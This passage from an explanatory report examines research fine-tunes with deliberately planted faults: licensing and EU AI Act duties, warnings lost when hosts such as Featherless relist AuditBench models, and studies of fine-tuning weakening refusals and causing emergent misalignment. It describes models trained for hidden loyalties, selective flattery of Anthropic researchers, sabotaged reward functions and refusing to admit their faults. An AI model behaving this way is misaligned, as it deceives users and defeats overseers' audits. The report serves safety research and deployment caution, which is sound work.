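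The law may also change. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that include many unenforceable ones. The proposals concern generative AI products in general, but a researcher who copies a company's standard terms could end up with unenforceable clauses.

### Better licences, and terms as social norms

People who want enforceable restrictions have tried writing them into the licence. Behavioural-use licences, often called RAILs ("responsible AI licences"), give broad permission to use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. Contractor and colleagues argued for them in 2022. The BigScience research collaboration used one for its language model BLOOM, and so did the makers of Stable Diffusion for their model. The open versions allow people to modify and share the model, including for money, as long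 as they pass the list on with it. Stable Diffusion's list includes deception, discrimination and certain medical and legal uses.

A RAIL puts the permission and the restrictions in one document, which removes the contradiction between an Apache tag and a research-only card. It also defines more precisely what users may not do. Most of its restrictions are narrow ones on harmful use, the kind Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce. Some supporters want standard clauses, with extra ones for fields such as healthcare, so that users don't have to study a new list of restrictions for every model.

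But a RAIL still needs either a copyright or an agreement to be binding. It also isn't an open-source licence under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use. The lists of banned uses can also be wrong. Henderson and Lemley argue that a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis could do harm if it became widespread. A more basic problem for research fine-tunes is that someone who mistakes a model organism for a normal chatbot may not be doing anything on the usual list, so the licence would need a separate term against deployment.

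Chae and colleagues would take a similar approach with Apache 2.0, and they have drafted the changes:

- The licence covers models and their outputs, and it grants "intellectual property or other rights" instead of only copyright.
- Anyone who shares a modified model must state in its model card that they changed it.
- Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 is attached as an exhibit, and the licensor can end the licence if a user seriously breaches it.
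- A new section makes clear that the licence gives no rights in the training data.

The draft wording would fix the contradiction in the university group's release. But it would not create a copyright, and where none exists, users don't need a licence and lose little if it is withdrawn. The draft also has no step at which users accept its terms. Chae and colleagues do recommend making users acknowledge safety information before downloading, and that acknowledgement might have more legal effect than the new wording.

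They also propose a safety card. The developer would name the base model and any other models that supplied training data or feedback, explain how it tuned the model for safety, and report what happened when testers asked for harmful things directly, through role play or over several turns. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues think knowing where a model's behaviour came from matters more. The card also carries a warning that its results apply only to that release and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again.

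For a detector or an ordinary fine-tune, this would be a large improvement on "More Information Needed". It suits model organisms less well because the template has spaces for discouraged uses and known failure modes but none for a fault the developer put in on purpose. A reader could easily miss one sentence about such a fault among several pages of boxes, so a researcher using the template for a model organism should put that sentence at the top.

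Even restrictions that no court would enforce may be worth having. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't make them. A company may obey a doubtful term to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. Machine learning researchers take these terms seriously, and one reportedly left Google because he believed it had trained a model on a competitor's outputs. Chae and colleagues hope to strengthen such norms with reports from users, badges for well-documented models, and removal of models that people repeatedly misuse.

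Norms also have drawbacks, because they mostly restrain people who care about following rules. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally circumventing safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley point out that it has no exception for good-faith research. That clause might lead a careful academic to drop a useful safety test, but a criminal would ignore it. Henderson and Lemley also worry that the terms give a false sense of security to people who assume someone could enforce them.

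These objections are weaker for a model organism whose card reads "do not deploy", because that restriction doesn't hinder auditing. It can also prevent accidental use, even if it isn't legally enforceable. But the warning has to include a reason, because users who have seen many routine disclaimers could mistake a bare "research only" for another.

### Duties that do not depend on the licence

Apache 2.0 excludes any warranty, makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the work is appropriate to use, and limits the contributors' liability as far as the law allows. A business that harms a customer with a research fine-tune will therefore usually have trouble making the researchers pay for the harm.

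The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that depend mostly on what a system is for. It puts the heaviest duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties. Three of the Act's rules are especially relevant to research fine-tunes.

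Article 2(6) of the EU's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems and models that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. A model organism used in a laboratory should qualify. But the exclusion depends on actual purpose, so it doesn't cover a company that uses the same weights to serve customers, even if the model card still labels them "research only".

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists this among the points that deployers still need to plan for after the 2026 amendments.

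Article 25 may not cover a downloaded adapter, because it applies to systems already on the market or in service, and an adapter in a public repository may be neither. That probably doesn't help the user, because someone who combines an adapter, a base model and an interface into a working tool, and puts it into service under their own name, fits the ordinary definition of a provider anyway.

A separate rule covers people who retrain general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that others build on. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a modifier should normally count as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Research fine-tunes use far less. AuditBench used 6,000 conversations to train one behaviour into a model, or 6 million tokens at a generous 1,000 tokens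 each. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the fine-tuning would need more than 800,000 times as many tokens to reach a third.

The threshold spares researchers much paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, as the AuditBench models show. The base model's developer must still document the original, but this part of the Act does not require anyone to document what the fine-tuning did. Anyone who uses the fine-tuned model in a high-risk system will have to find that out themselves.

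Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties have not started yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
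|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

By October only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out. The July law also softened a duty that already applies to deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

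### A clinic with a research-only model

Suppose a clinic in the EU downloads a research adapter that ranks messages from patients by how urgently they need care. The model card is marked "research only", the licence tag is Apache 2.0, and nobody at the clinic has clicked to accept any terms. The clinic connects the adapter to its inbox, and staff answer messages in the ranked order.

The researchers would struggle to stop the clinic, for the same reasons as the university group. Meta might be in a better position if the base model is Llama, but its policy forbids unlicensed medical practice, and this clinic is licensed. If the researchers had used a RAIL that banned medical advice, and had made users click to accept it, they could at least point to a specific promise. The clinic could still argue that sorting an inbox isn't giving advice.

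The AI Act's research exclusion doesn't cover the clinic, because it is using the tool to treat patients. The tool could be high-risk for two reasons. Annex III covers systems for triaging emergency patients, which might include this one if people write to the clinic in emergencies. EU law also generally treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The clinic gave the adapter a medical purpose, which the researchers had not done. If the tool is a device that needs outside assessment, it can also fall under the Annex I rules. If both annexes apply, the provider should follow the assessment procedure in the product law. Device law has special conditions for health institutions that make devices for their own use. These could change the answer, so the clinic would need legal advice.

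If the tool is high-risk and the clinic launches it after the relevant date, the clinic will probably count as its provider. It would need to manage the tool's risks, document how it works, show that it is accurate enough, keep logs and arrange for people to oversee it. It would also have to account for the data used to develop a model it didn't train. The HarmThoughts-3B card is detailed for a research adapter but still has no accuracy results. The clinic would have to collect much of the missing evidence itself, and a commercial product with the right approvals might well be cheaper. The compute threshold doesn't affect the clinic, because it hasn't trained anything.

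Medical-device law and data protection law already apply to the tool, so the postponed dates don't make it safe to launch today. Data protection law gives health information extra protection and may require the clinic to assess the risks before it starts. Running the adapter on its own computers would avoid sending patients' messages to an outside company, but the clinic would still be responsible for how it processes them.

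The clinic could also face a negligence claim. If the adapter puts a message about chest pain at the bottom of the list and the patient is harmed, the clinic will have to explain why it relied on a tool that its makers had described as for research only. That description is evidence that the clinic was warned and went ahead, whether or not it was a binding contract term. The clinic's case would be even worse if it had never tested the adapter on its own messages.

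The clinic could use the adapter more safely by running it on old messages, comparing its rankings with what doctors decided at the time, and keeping the results away from patient care. That is much closer to research, though the clinic would still need a lawful basis for using the records and probably ethical approval. It could also use a model only to separate billing questions from appointment requests, which is less likely to count as high-risk. Someone would still have to read the billing messages promptly, because patients sometimes mention a new symptom in a complaint about an invoice.

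## What happens to the stated purpose when a model is copied or hosted by others?

Many people get a model from somebody other than its maker, and the "research only" warning often doesn't come with it. On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called README.md, stored beside the weights. For an adapter that auditing-agents trained to become peppier as a conversation goes on, the README is 5 kilobytes and the weights are 3.3 gigabytes. The model runs just as well without the README, so people have no technical reason to copy the file.

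### How models travel

The simplest way to re-host a model is to download its files and publish them from another account, which sets its own card, licence tag and access rules. According to the Hugging Face card for *scimt dispatch final v1*, the project started from "the ungated byte-equivalent mirror" of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The mirror's files are identical to Google's, but users can download them without accepting terms because a gate is a setting on a web page, not part of the file. Unsloth, which published that mirror, also distributes Llama, and its card for *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* at least refers readers to Meta's original card for details.

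Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes less memory. The FP8 format uses one byte per weight instead of the usual two, which halves the model's size. The rounding usually changes behaviour only slightly, but any test results on the original card describe the unrounded model. Quantised copies are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found that 13 of the 18 models made directly from it were quantised. Each has its own page, so whoever made it has to copy the original card to that page.

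Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Featherless' *SAIJO1233/Gemma3-1b-SFT_Teached* (2026) describes a merge of two fine-tunes using TIES, a method that keeps the larger changes from each and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down. Whoever merges them would have to read both models' cards and carry over both sets of warnings and licence terms. Merging can combine the models' faults as well as their strengths, although Featherless presents it as a way to combine strengths. Even merging an adapter into its own base model loses a record of what the base was, because the adapter's settings file, which names it, is no longer needed.

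Someone can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. The new training may weaken a planted fault or leave it intact. Training software often generates the new model's card from the data available to it, such as the settings used in the latest round, so the card may omit the original model's stated purpose.

A commercial host downloads the weights, runs them on its own computers and writes its own page about the model. Its customers never handle the files, so they see only the parts of the model card that the host passes on.

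### The Featherless listings

Featherless, a commercial host, offers many models from Hugging Face. Several come from an account called introspection-auditing, where Shenoy, Yang and colleagues released the models from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), their research on making fine-tuned models describe their own hidden behaviour. The models' names match behaviours in AuditBench, a set of models with hidden faults, and Sheshadri and colleagues explain each behaviour in their paper.

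Featherless' *introspection-auditing/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-transcripts-contextual-optimism* (2026) describes the model as "designed for general-purpose conversational AI" and recommends it for "Advanced Conversational Agents", complex questions, long-form writing and reasoning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a model with contextual optimism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The word "transcripts" in the name means the model learned this from example conversations. Shenoy and colleagues tested a transcript-trained model with this behaviour, probably the same one, and it never admitted to it, whether they asked directly or tried to trick it into confessing.

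On its page for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty*, Featherless notes that the model card gives no details of the training data or of what makes the model different. It says the model is for general language generation, but adds that the name suggests "specific, undisclosed applications". In a longer version of the page, Featherless guesses that one application might be "secret-loyalty" document synthesis. In fact, "synth-doc" describes the training. The model learned its secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, from synthetic documents about the fictional assistant PRISM-4. In the longer version, Featherless also sensibly advises users to be cautious and run their own tests before deploying the model.

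A third model has the "reward wireheading" behaviour. When it writes a reward function, a program that scores an AI system during training, it includes a flaw that lets the system earn a high score without doing the task. This fault could matter more to a customer than the other two, because programmers often copy a chatbot's code without studying every line. However, few customers would ask for a reward function.

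Featherless says the model cards for the secret loyalty and wireheading models were mostly blank, so the evidence doesn't suggest that it removed a warning. The only explanations were in the research papers and, for people who could decode them, the models' names. (The contextual optimism page doesn't mention the state of that model's card.) Featherless probably generates its descriptions automatically, since nearly everything in them follows from a model's name, size and base. As a result, readers see a generic recommendation where there should have been a warning. Hugging Face also adds text automatically, and it supplies the loading instructions for an AuditBench model that defends the dignity of inanimate objects just as it would for any other model.

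There is no evidence that any of these listings led to harm, or that anyone built a real product on one of the models. The pages for the contextual optimism and secret loyalty models had no customer reviews. AuditBench models do get reused, but sometimes for their intended purpose. The LessWrong post *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, for example, describes using them for further auditing research. The faults are also narrow. Somebody who never claims to work at Anthropic should see nothing odd from the contextual optimism model. The models trained on synthetic documents learned their behaviour as belonging to PRISM-4, and Sheshadri and colleagues told them to play PRISM-4 during testing, so a customer who doesn't use that name may see less of the fault. Customers would still be relying on luck to avoid these faults.

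### A description that may belong to another model

A detailed description can also be wrong. The name of Featherless' *model-organisms-for-real/gemma-3-1b-narrow-sft-military-hh-rlhf-benign50* (2026) suggests a version of Google's Gemma 3 with a military theme. But the text describes a "letter organism", a version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 trained to start its answers with certain letters more often than usual.

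The description probably belongs to a different model. Featherless gives much the same description for a Gemma model with "italian-food" in its name and for one with "military-submarine". Hugging Face has a collection titled "Military Submarine" that includes a military-themed model from the same group, which suggests that the names are right. The simplest explanation is that the researchers copied one card across a series of models, though Featherless could have introduced the mistake. Anyone with the files could quickly check the base model, because Gemma and OLMo have different internal layouts.

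This page states clearly that the model is for AI safety research, so it is much better than a blank one. But a careful user who followed it would count the first letters of the answers, find nothing unusual, and perhaps conclude that the model was harmless. The licence may also be wrong. It is listed as Apache 2.0, but Google's Gemma licence requires people who pass on a modified version to include a copy of Google's terms. If the name is right, the listing gives users permission that the researchers may not have had the right to give.

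### How often licences and cards change

Licence changes of this kind are common. Laufer and colleagues collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each fine-tune to the model its uploader named as its parent. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence. The changes mostly ran in one direction, and Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Most of the Gemma and Llama licences came early in that order and Apache 2.0 came later. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both permissive.

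Cards also got shorter, with a parent's card about twice as long as its child's on average. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantised copies, so it probably comes from the training software. A quantised copy might need only a single line linking to the parent's card, so a short card isn't necessarily a bad one. Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length and wording but didn't check whether particular warnings were carried over.

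Their data also leaves out models whose uploaders didn't name a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 29.6% of Hugging Face models declare a base model. Some of the rest are original models, but an undeclared copy gives users no link back to the original model's card.

To compare the licences of models with those of the applications that use them, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched Python programs on GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models and checked that each program loaded the model. Of the 362,424 links between models and applications where they could classify both licences, they counted 35.5% as conflicts. In most of these conflicts, the model had a licence written specially for machine learning models, such as Llama's, and the application had a permissive licence.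 Only 0.4% of the links from models with such specialised licences led to an application with the same type of licence.

The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. It fell to 1.1% with a compatibility table from an earlier study and to 3.2% with the European Commission's. Jewitt and colleagues think those tables miss conflicts because they weren't designed for machine learning licences, many of which require an application to include the model's original terms. This is a fair point, but an application on GitHub may contain only a line of code naming the model. Each user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where the original card and any gate still apply. The application's developer hasn't necessarily redistributed anything, so the 35.5% is better read as how often the application's own licence omits the restrictions than as how often people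 break the law.

In the 2026 follow-up study, some of the same researchers looked for the documents that permissive licences require. People who redistribute a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 must include the licence text and keep existing copyright notices. Of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, 171 (4.2%) included the full text and 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, where programmers usually put the licence in its own file, 74.2% had both. Hugging Face users usually choose a label in the model card's settings.

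Even when a model was fully documented, the information rarely carried over to applications. The researchers followed 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications and found the model's copyright notice in 121 of the applications, or 5.75%. They counted only exact matches, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so they would have missed reworded notices. Some of these applications may also only name the model without containing a copy of it.

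None of the three studies counted safety warnings. But if developers lose 94% of the notices that a licence requires them to keep when passing a model on, they probably won't reliably pass on a voluntary warning on a model card either. They might take more care over a warning about a planted fault than over a copyright line, because the fault affects whether their product works.

### Keeping the warning attached

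A model's name is the easiest place to put a warning. On the Featherless page for the secret loyalty model, the name was the only clue to the model's purpose, and not a very good one. A name such as "trained-to-favour-russia-do-not-deploy" would be ugly but hard to misread, although anyone can rename a copy.

Researchers could also write the warning into the weights file. The common safetensors format has a header with room for short text notes, which would survive renaming and re-uploading. But most software doesn't display these notes, and quantising or merging a model creates a new file, which may not include them. Someone who wants to remove a note can also delete it in seconds.

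A warning in the chat template might reach more of a host's customers. This small file sets how the software lays out a conversation for the model, and hosts generally need it for the model to work properly. It can include a default instruction to the model, such as to tell users at the start of each chat that it has a deliberate fault. However, customers can usually replace the default, and a model trained not to admit the fault might not follow it. The instruction could also change the behaviour that researchers want to study, so they would have to remove it first.

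Digital signatures could help detect tampering and mix-ups. The maker would compute a fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if any byte changes), put it in the model card and sign the card. A host could then confirm that the card came from the maker and described those exact weights. The signature doesn't show that the card is true or complete. The fingerprint also stops matching once someone quantises, merges or fine-tunes the model, which are the steps where information tends to get lost. Whoever makes the new version would have to sign a new card that refers to the old one.

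Some researchers already record a model's history in detail. jbostock's *scimt dispatch models v1* includes a file listing the exact versions of the source material, the number and size of the files, and receipts for the copying. Standard formats for this kind of record, called software bills of materials, already exist, and their designers are extending them to AI models. They would make it easier to trace a merged model back to both parent models. But as Jewitt and colleagues point out, such tools depend on reliable information about a model's history, and often that information doesn't exist.

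Rules for hosts could have the widest effect, because one company's decision covers thousands of models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identifies Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy for much the same reason. Hugging Face already asks for licence files in its policy but doesn't enforce this, according to Jewitt and colleagues. The site grew from about 300,000 models in August 2023 to 1.9 million two years later, which is too many to check by hand. A host could automatically reject blank model cards, but some people would then fill them with boilerplate.

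Hosts could adopt a more modest rule without understanding the models. They would show the maker's card unchanged, pass on any gate or licence from the original page, and not suggest uses for a model whose maker hasn't stated any. The Featherless page for the contextual optimism model, which is built on Llama 3.3, mentions neither the licence nor the gate that Meta attaches to the original. Under this rule, Featherless would have had to leave the intended use of the secret loyalty model blank. A blank is less useful than a warning, but it might prompt a customer to look for the paper. The rule wouldn't have corrected the military model's description if the researchers themselves had copied the wrong card.

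## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned for one narrow purpose?

Even an accurate model card usually describes only the change the model's maker intended. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data, and the maker may never have checked for it. A fine-tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests, behave worse in general, or lose skills that the base model had. Tests often don't distinguish between these side effects, although a model can have one without the others.

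### Why a narrow change can spread

If uᵢ is a prompt in the fine-tuning data, aᵢ the answer that goes with it and θ the base model's weights, the training program looks for the change Δθ that makes those answers most probable, by minimising

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The training loss is computed only on the training examples. A change to the weights that fits those examples but worsens the model's answers on other subjects scores just as well as one that leaves those answers alone. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, fine-tuning is likely to have some effect on those other answers.

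Refusals may be especially easy to disturb. Standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tries to correct. Harmless training examples can change how a model begins its answers, so they could weaken refusals by accident. Safety training can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. But such training is the responsibility of the base model's developer, and a researcher who makes a small adapter usually has to work with the safety training already in place.

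Narrow training data may be easiest to fit with a general change in behaviour. A model trained on thousands of bad answers to legal questions, for example, could fit them by learning to give bad legal advice or by learning to give bad advice about everything. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues which found that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules but didn't find a convincing one that fitted the narrow data equally well and did less damage elsewhere. Other schedules might still work.

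### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca data, 31.8% of the answers got the worst rating.

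Adding 500 safety examples to the training data reduced this to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the model remained less safe than the original. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, so a test that covered only other categories would have made the model look safer than it was.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, but later studies found similar effects in newer models. They also found that the effects are hard to measure.

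### Unstable safety scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether a safety score stays the same when the experiment is repeated. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset from Databricks, using 14,624 examples in each dataset. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. This gave 100 models, and a control experiment added 50 more.

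Another AI model judged whether the models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories. Fine-tuning made the models comply substantially more often in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, two versions of the Llama model that differed only in their random seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. A researcher who trained one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily mistake a gap of that size for proof that the method worked.

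Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on the same model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult Asian students and criticised the user for making it, but wrote the insults when given the same request again.

In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This made it only slightly less safe, which suggests that most of the damage came from the new content or style of the datasets' original answers, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. A research fine-tune usually has to learn something new, so its maker can't avoid the problem by training only on the base model's own answers.

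Some members of the same Canadian team later got more reassuring results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer.

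The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and the later one mainly counted harmful answers while the earlier one counted compliance. A model can comply with a request for insults by writing something harmless, as one of the Llama models in the 2025 study did. The result for the final pass is probably more relevant to users, since people normally keep the version that does best at its intended task, and that was usually the last one.

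### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals may still be pleasant until somebody asks it for something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't warn about them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

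Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups of models. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second group was trained on the same insecure code, the researchers suggested that the apparent intention behind the code made the difference.

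The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues used these questions, each in three formats, to test a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that they had trained on good or bad examples from four fields. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

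| Field of the training data | Misaligned after good examples | Misaligned after bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% |
| Law | 0.33% | 25.29% |
| Medicine | 0.00% | 19.75% |
| Security advice | 0.12% | 26.25% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning on bad legal or security advice had a much larger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code, but just over half the model's answers were still coherent and not misaligned. Someone who tried such a model for a few minutes might not notice anything wrong.

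### What causes it, and how far it goes

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model already knows how to imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect represented a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

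In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four downloadable models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This would explain how a few thousand examples can have such a broad effect, since the model already learned about villains during pretraining and fine-tuning only has to make it act like one more often.

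The broad change is more than a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. They also produced the effect in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy.

However, some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment may have other causes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned one model on odd aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, neither of which is malicious. On the usual eight questions, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues got a similar rate from insecure code. The misaligned answers could come from a bad persona,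 weaker safeguards or lost ability, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes. Nearly a quarter of the first model's answers were incoherent.

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight bad behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, their score is

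Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

These scores need careful interpretation because the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the relevant questions before fine-tuning. For a model that started at 50%, Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 would mean an increase to about 71%. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they couldn't measure the differences between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found to matter.

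Their results still show how much a single score can miss. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on the usual eight questions across all eight base models, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. So two models with the same published misalignment rate may need quite different precautions.

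### Toxicity in fine-tunes that people share

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained for them. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) also tested models that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. They started with six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. For each, they trained an adapter on the Dolly dataset and found two popular public fine-tunes. They gave every model 2,400 prompts, many of them likely to provoke abuse, and used a hate speech classifier to count the toxic answers.

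| Base model | Toxic answers before fine-tuning | After training on Dolly | In two public fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% and 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% and 5.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.1% | 8.8% | 2.4% and 6.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% and 0.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% and 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 3.6% and 4.8% |

The Dolly dataset isn't meant to contain toxic text, but training on it increased toxicity in five of the six models. Gemma 2B went from about 26 toxic answers to about 211, a higher rate than the 5.0% for the version from before Google trained it to follow instructions.

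The public fine-tunes were less predictable. Six of the twelve stayed within half a percentage point of their base model, while one version of Phi-3 went from 3.5% to 10.0%. The purpose of a fine-tune didn't reliably predict its toxicity either. On the most provocative prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for German was less toxic than its base model, but one adapted for Chinese was more toxic. A version of Gemma 2 2B whose maker had tried to reduce its refusals gave toxic answers only 0.8% of the time, so a model that refuses less isn't necessarily more toxic.

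None of the twelve fine-tunes came with published safety results. All were small and are now more than two years old, so their exact toxicity rates are a poor guide to current models. But they show that a user can't infer a fine-tune's toxicity from its base model's results or its stated purpose.

### Lost skills that look like lost safety

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Domingues and colleagues tested their eight models on knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Two lost about six or seven percentage points on average, while the others changed by less than two. Coherence declined more, with the share of coherent answers falling in all eight models and by more than 26 points in one.

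The most relevant result for detectors comes from models that learned to give very short answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on yes-or-no questions and on multiple-choice science questions, where the right answer is a single letter. Some of these models then answered unsafe questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks text for harmful content, rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the models had become dangerous, when they had stopped giving conversational answers.

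Lost skills can also make a model look safer. A model that can no longer give a usable answer to a harmful request may score well on safety without having learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues suspected something like this when extra training didn't always produce more harmful answers.

Skill loss and the other side effects can occur separately. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models became less safe but were still good at ordinary tasks. Training an adapter may be less likely to cause skill loss than full fine-tuning, since earlier research that Hawkins and colleagues cite found that LoRA causes less forgetting outside the subject of the training data.

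### Which research fine-tunes are most exposed

None of these studies tested HAG-Qwen, HarmThoughts-3B or the AuditBench models, so their risks have to be judged from how their makers trained them.

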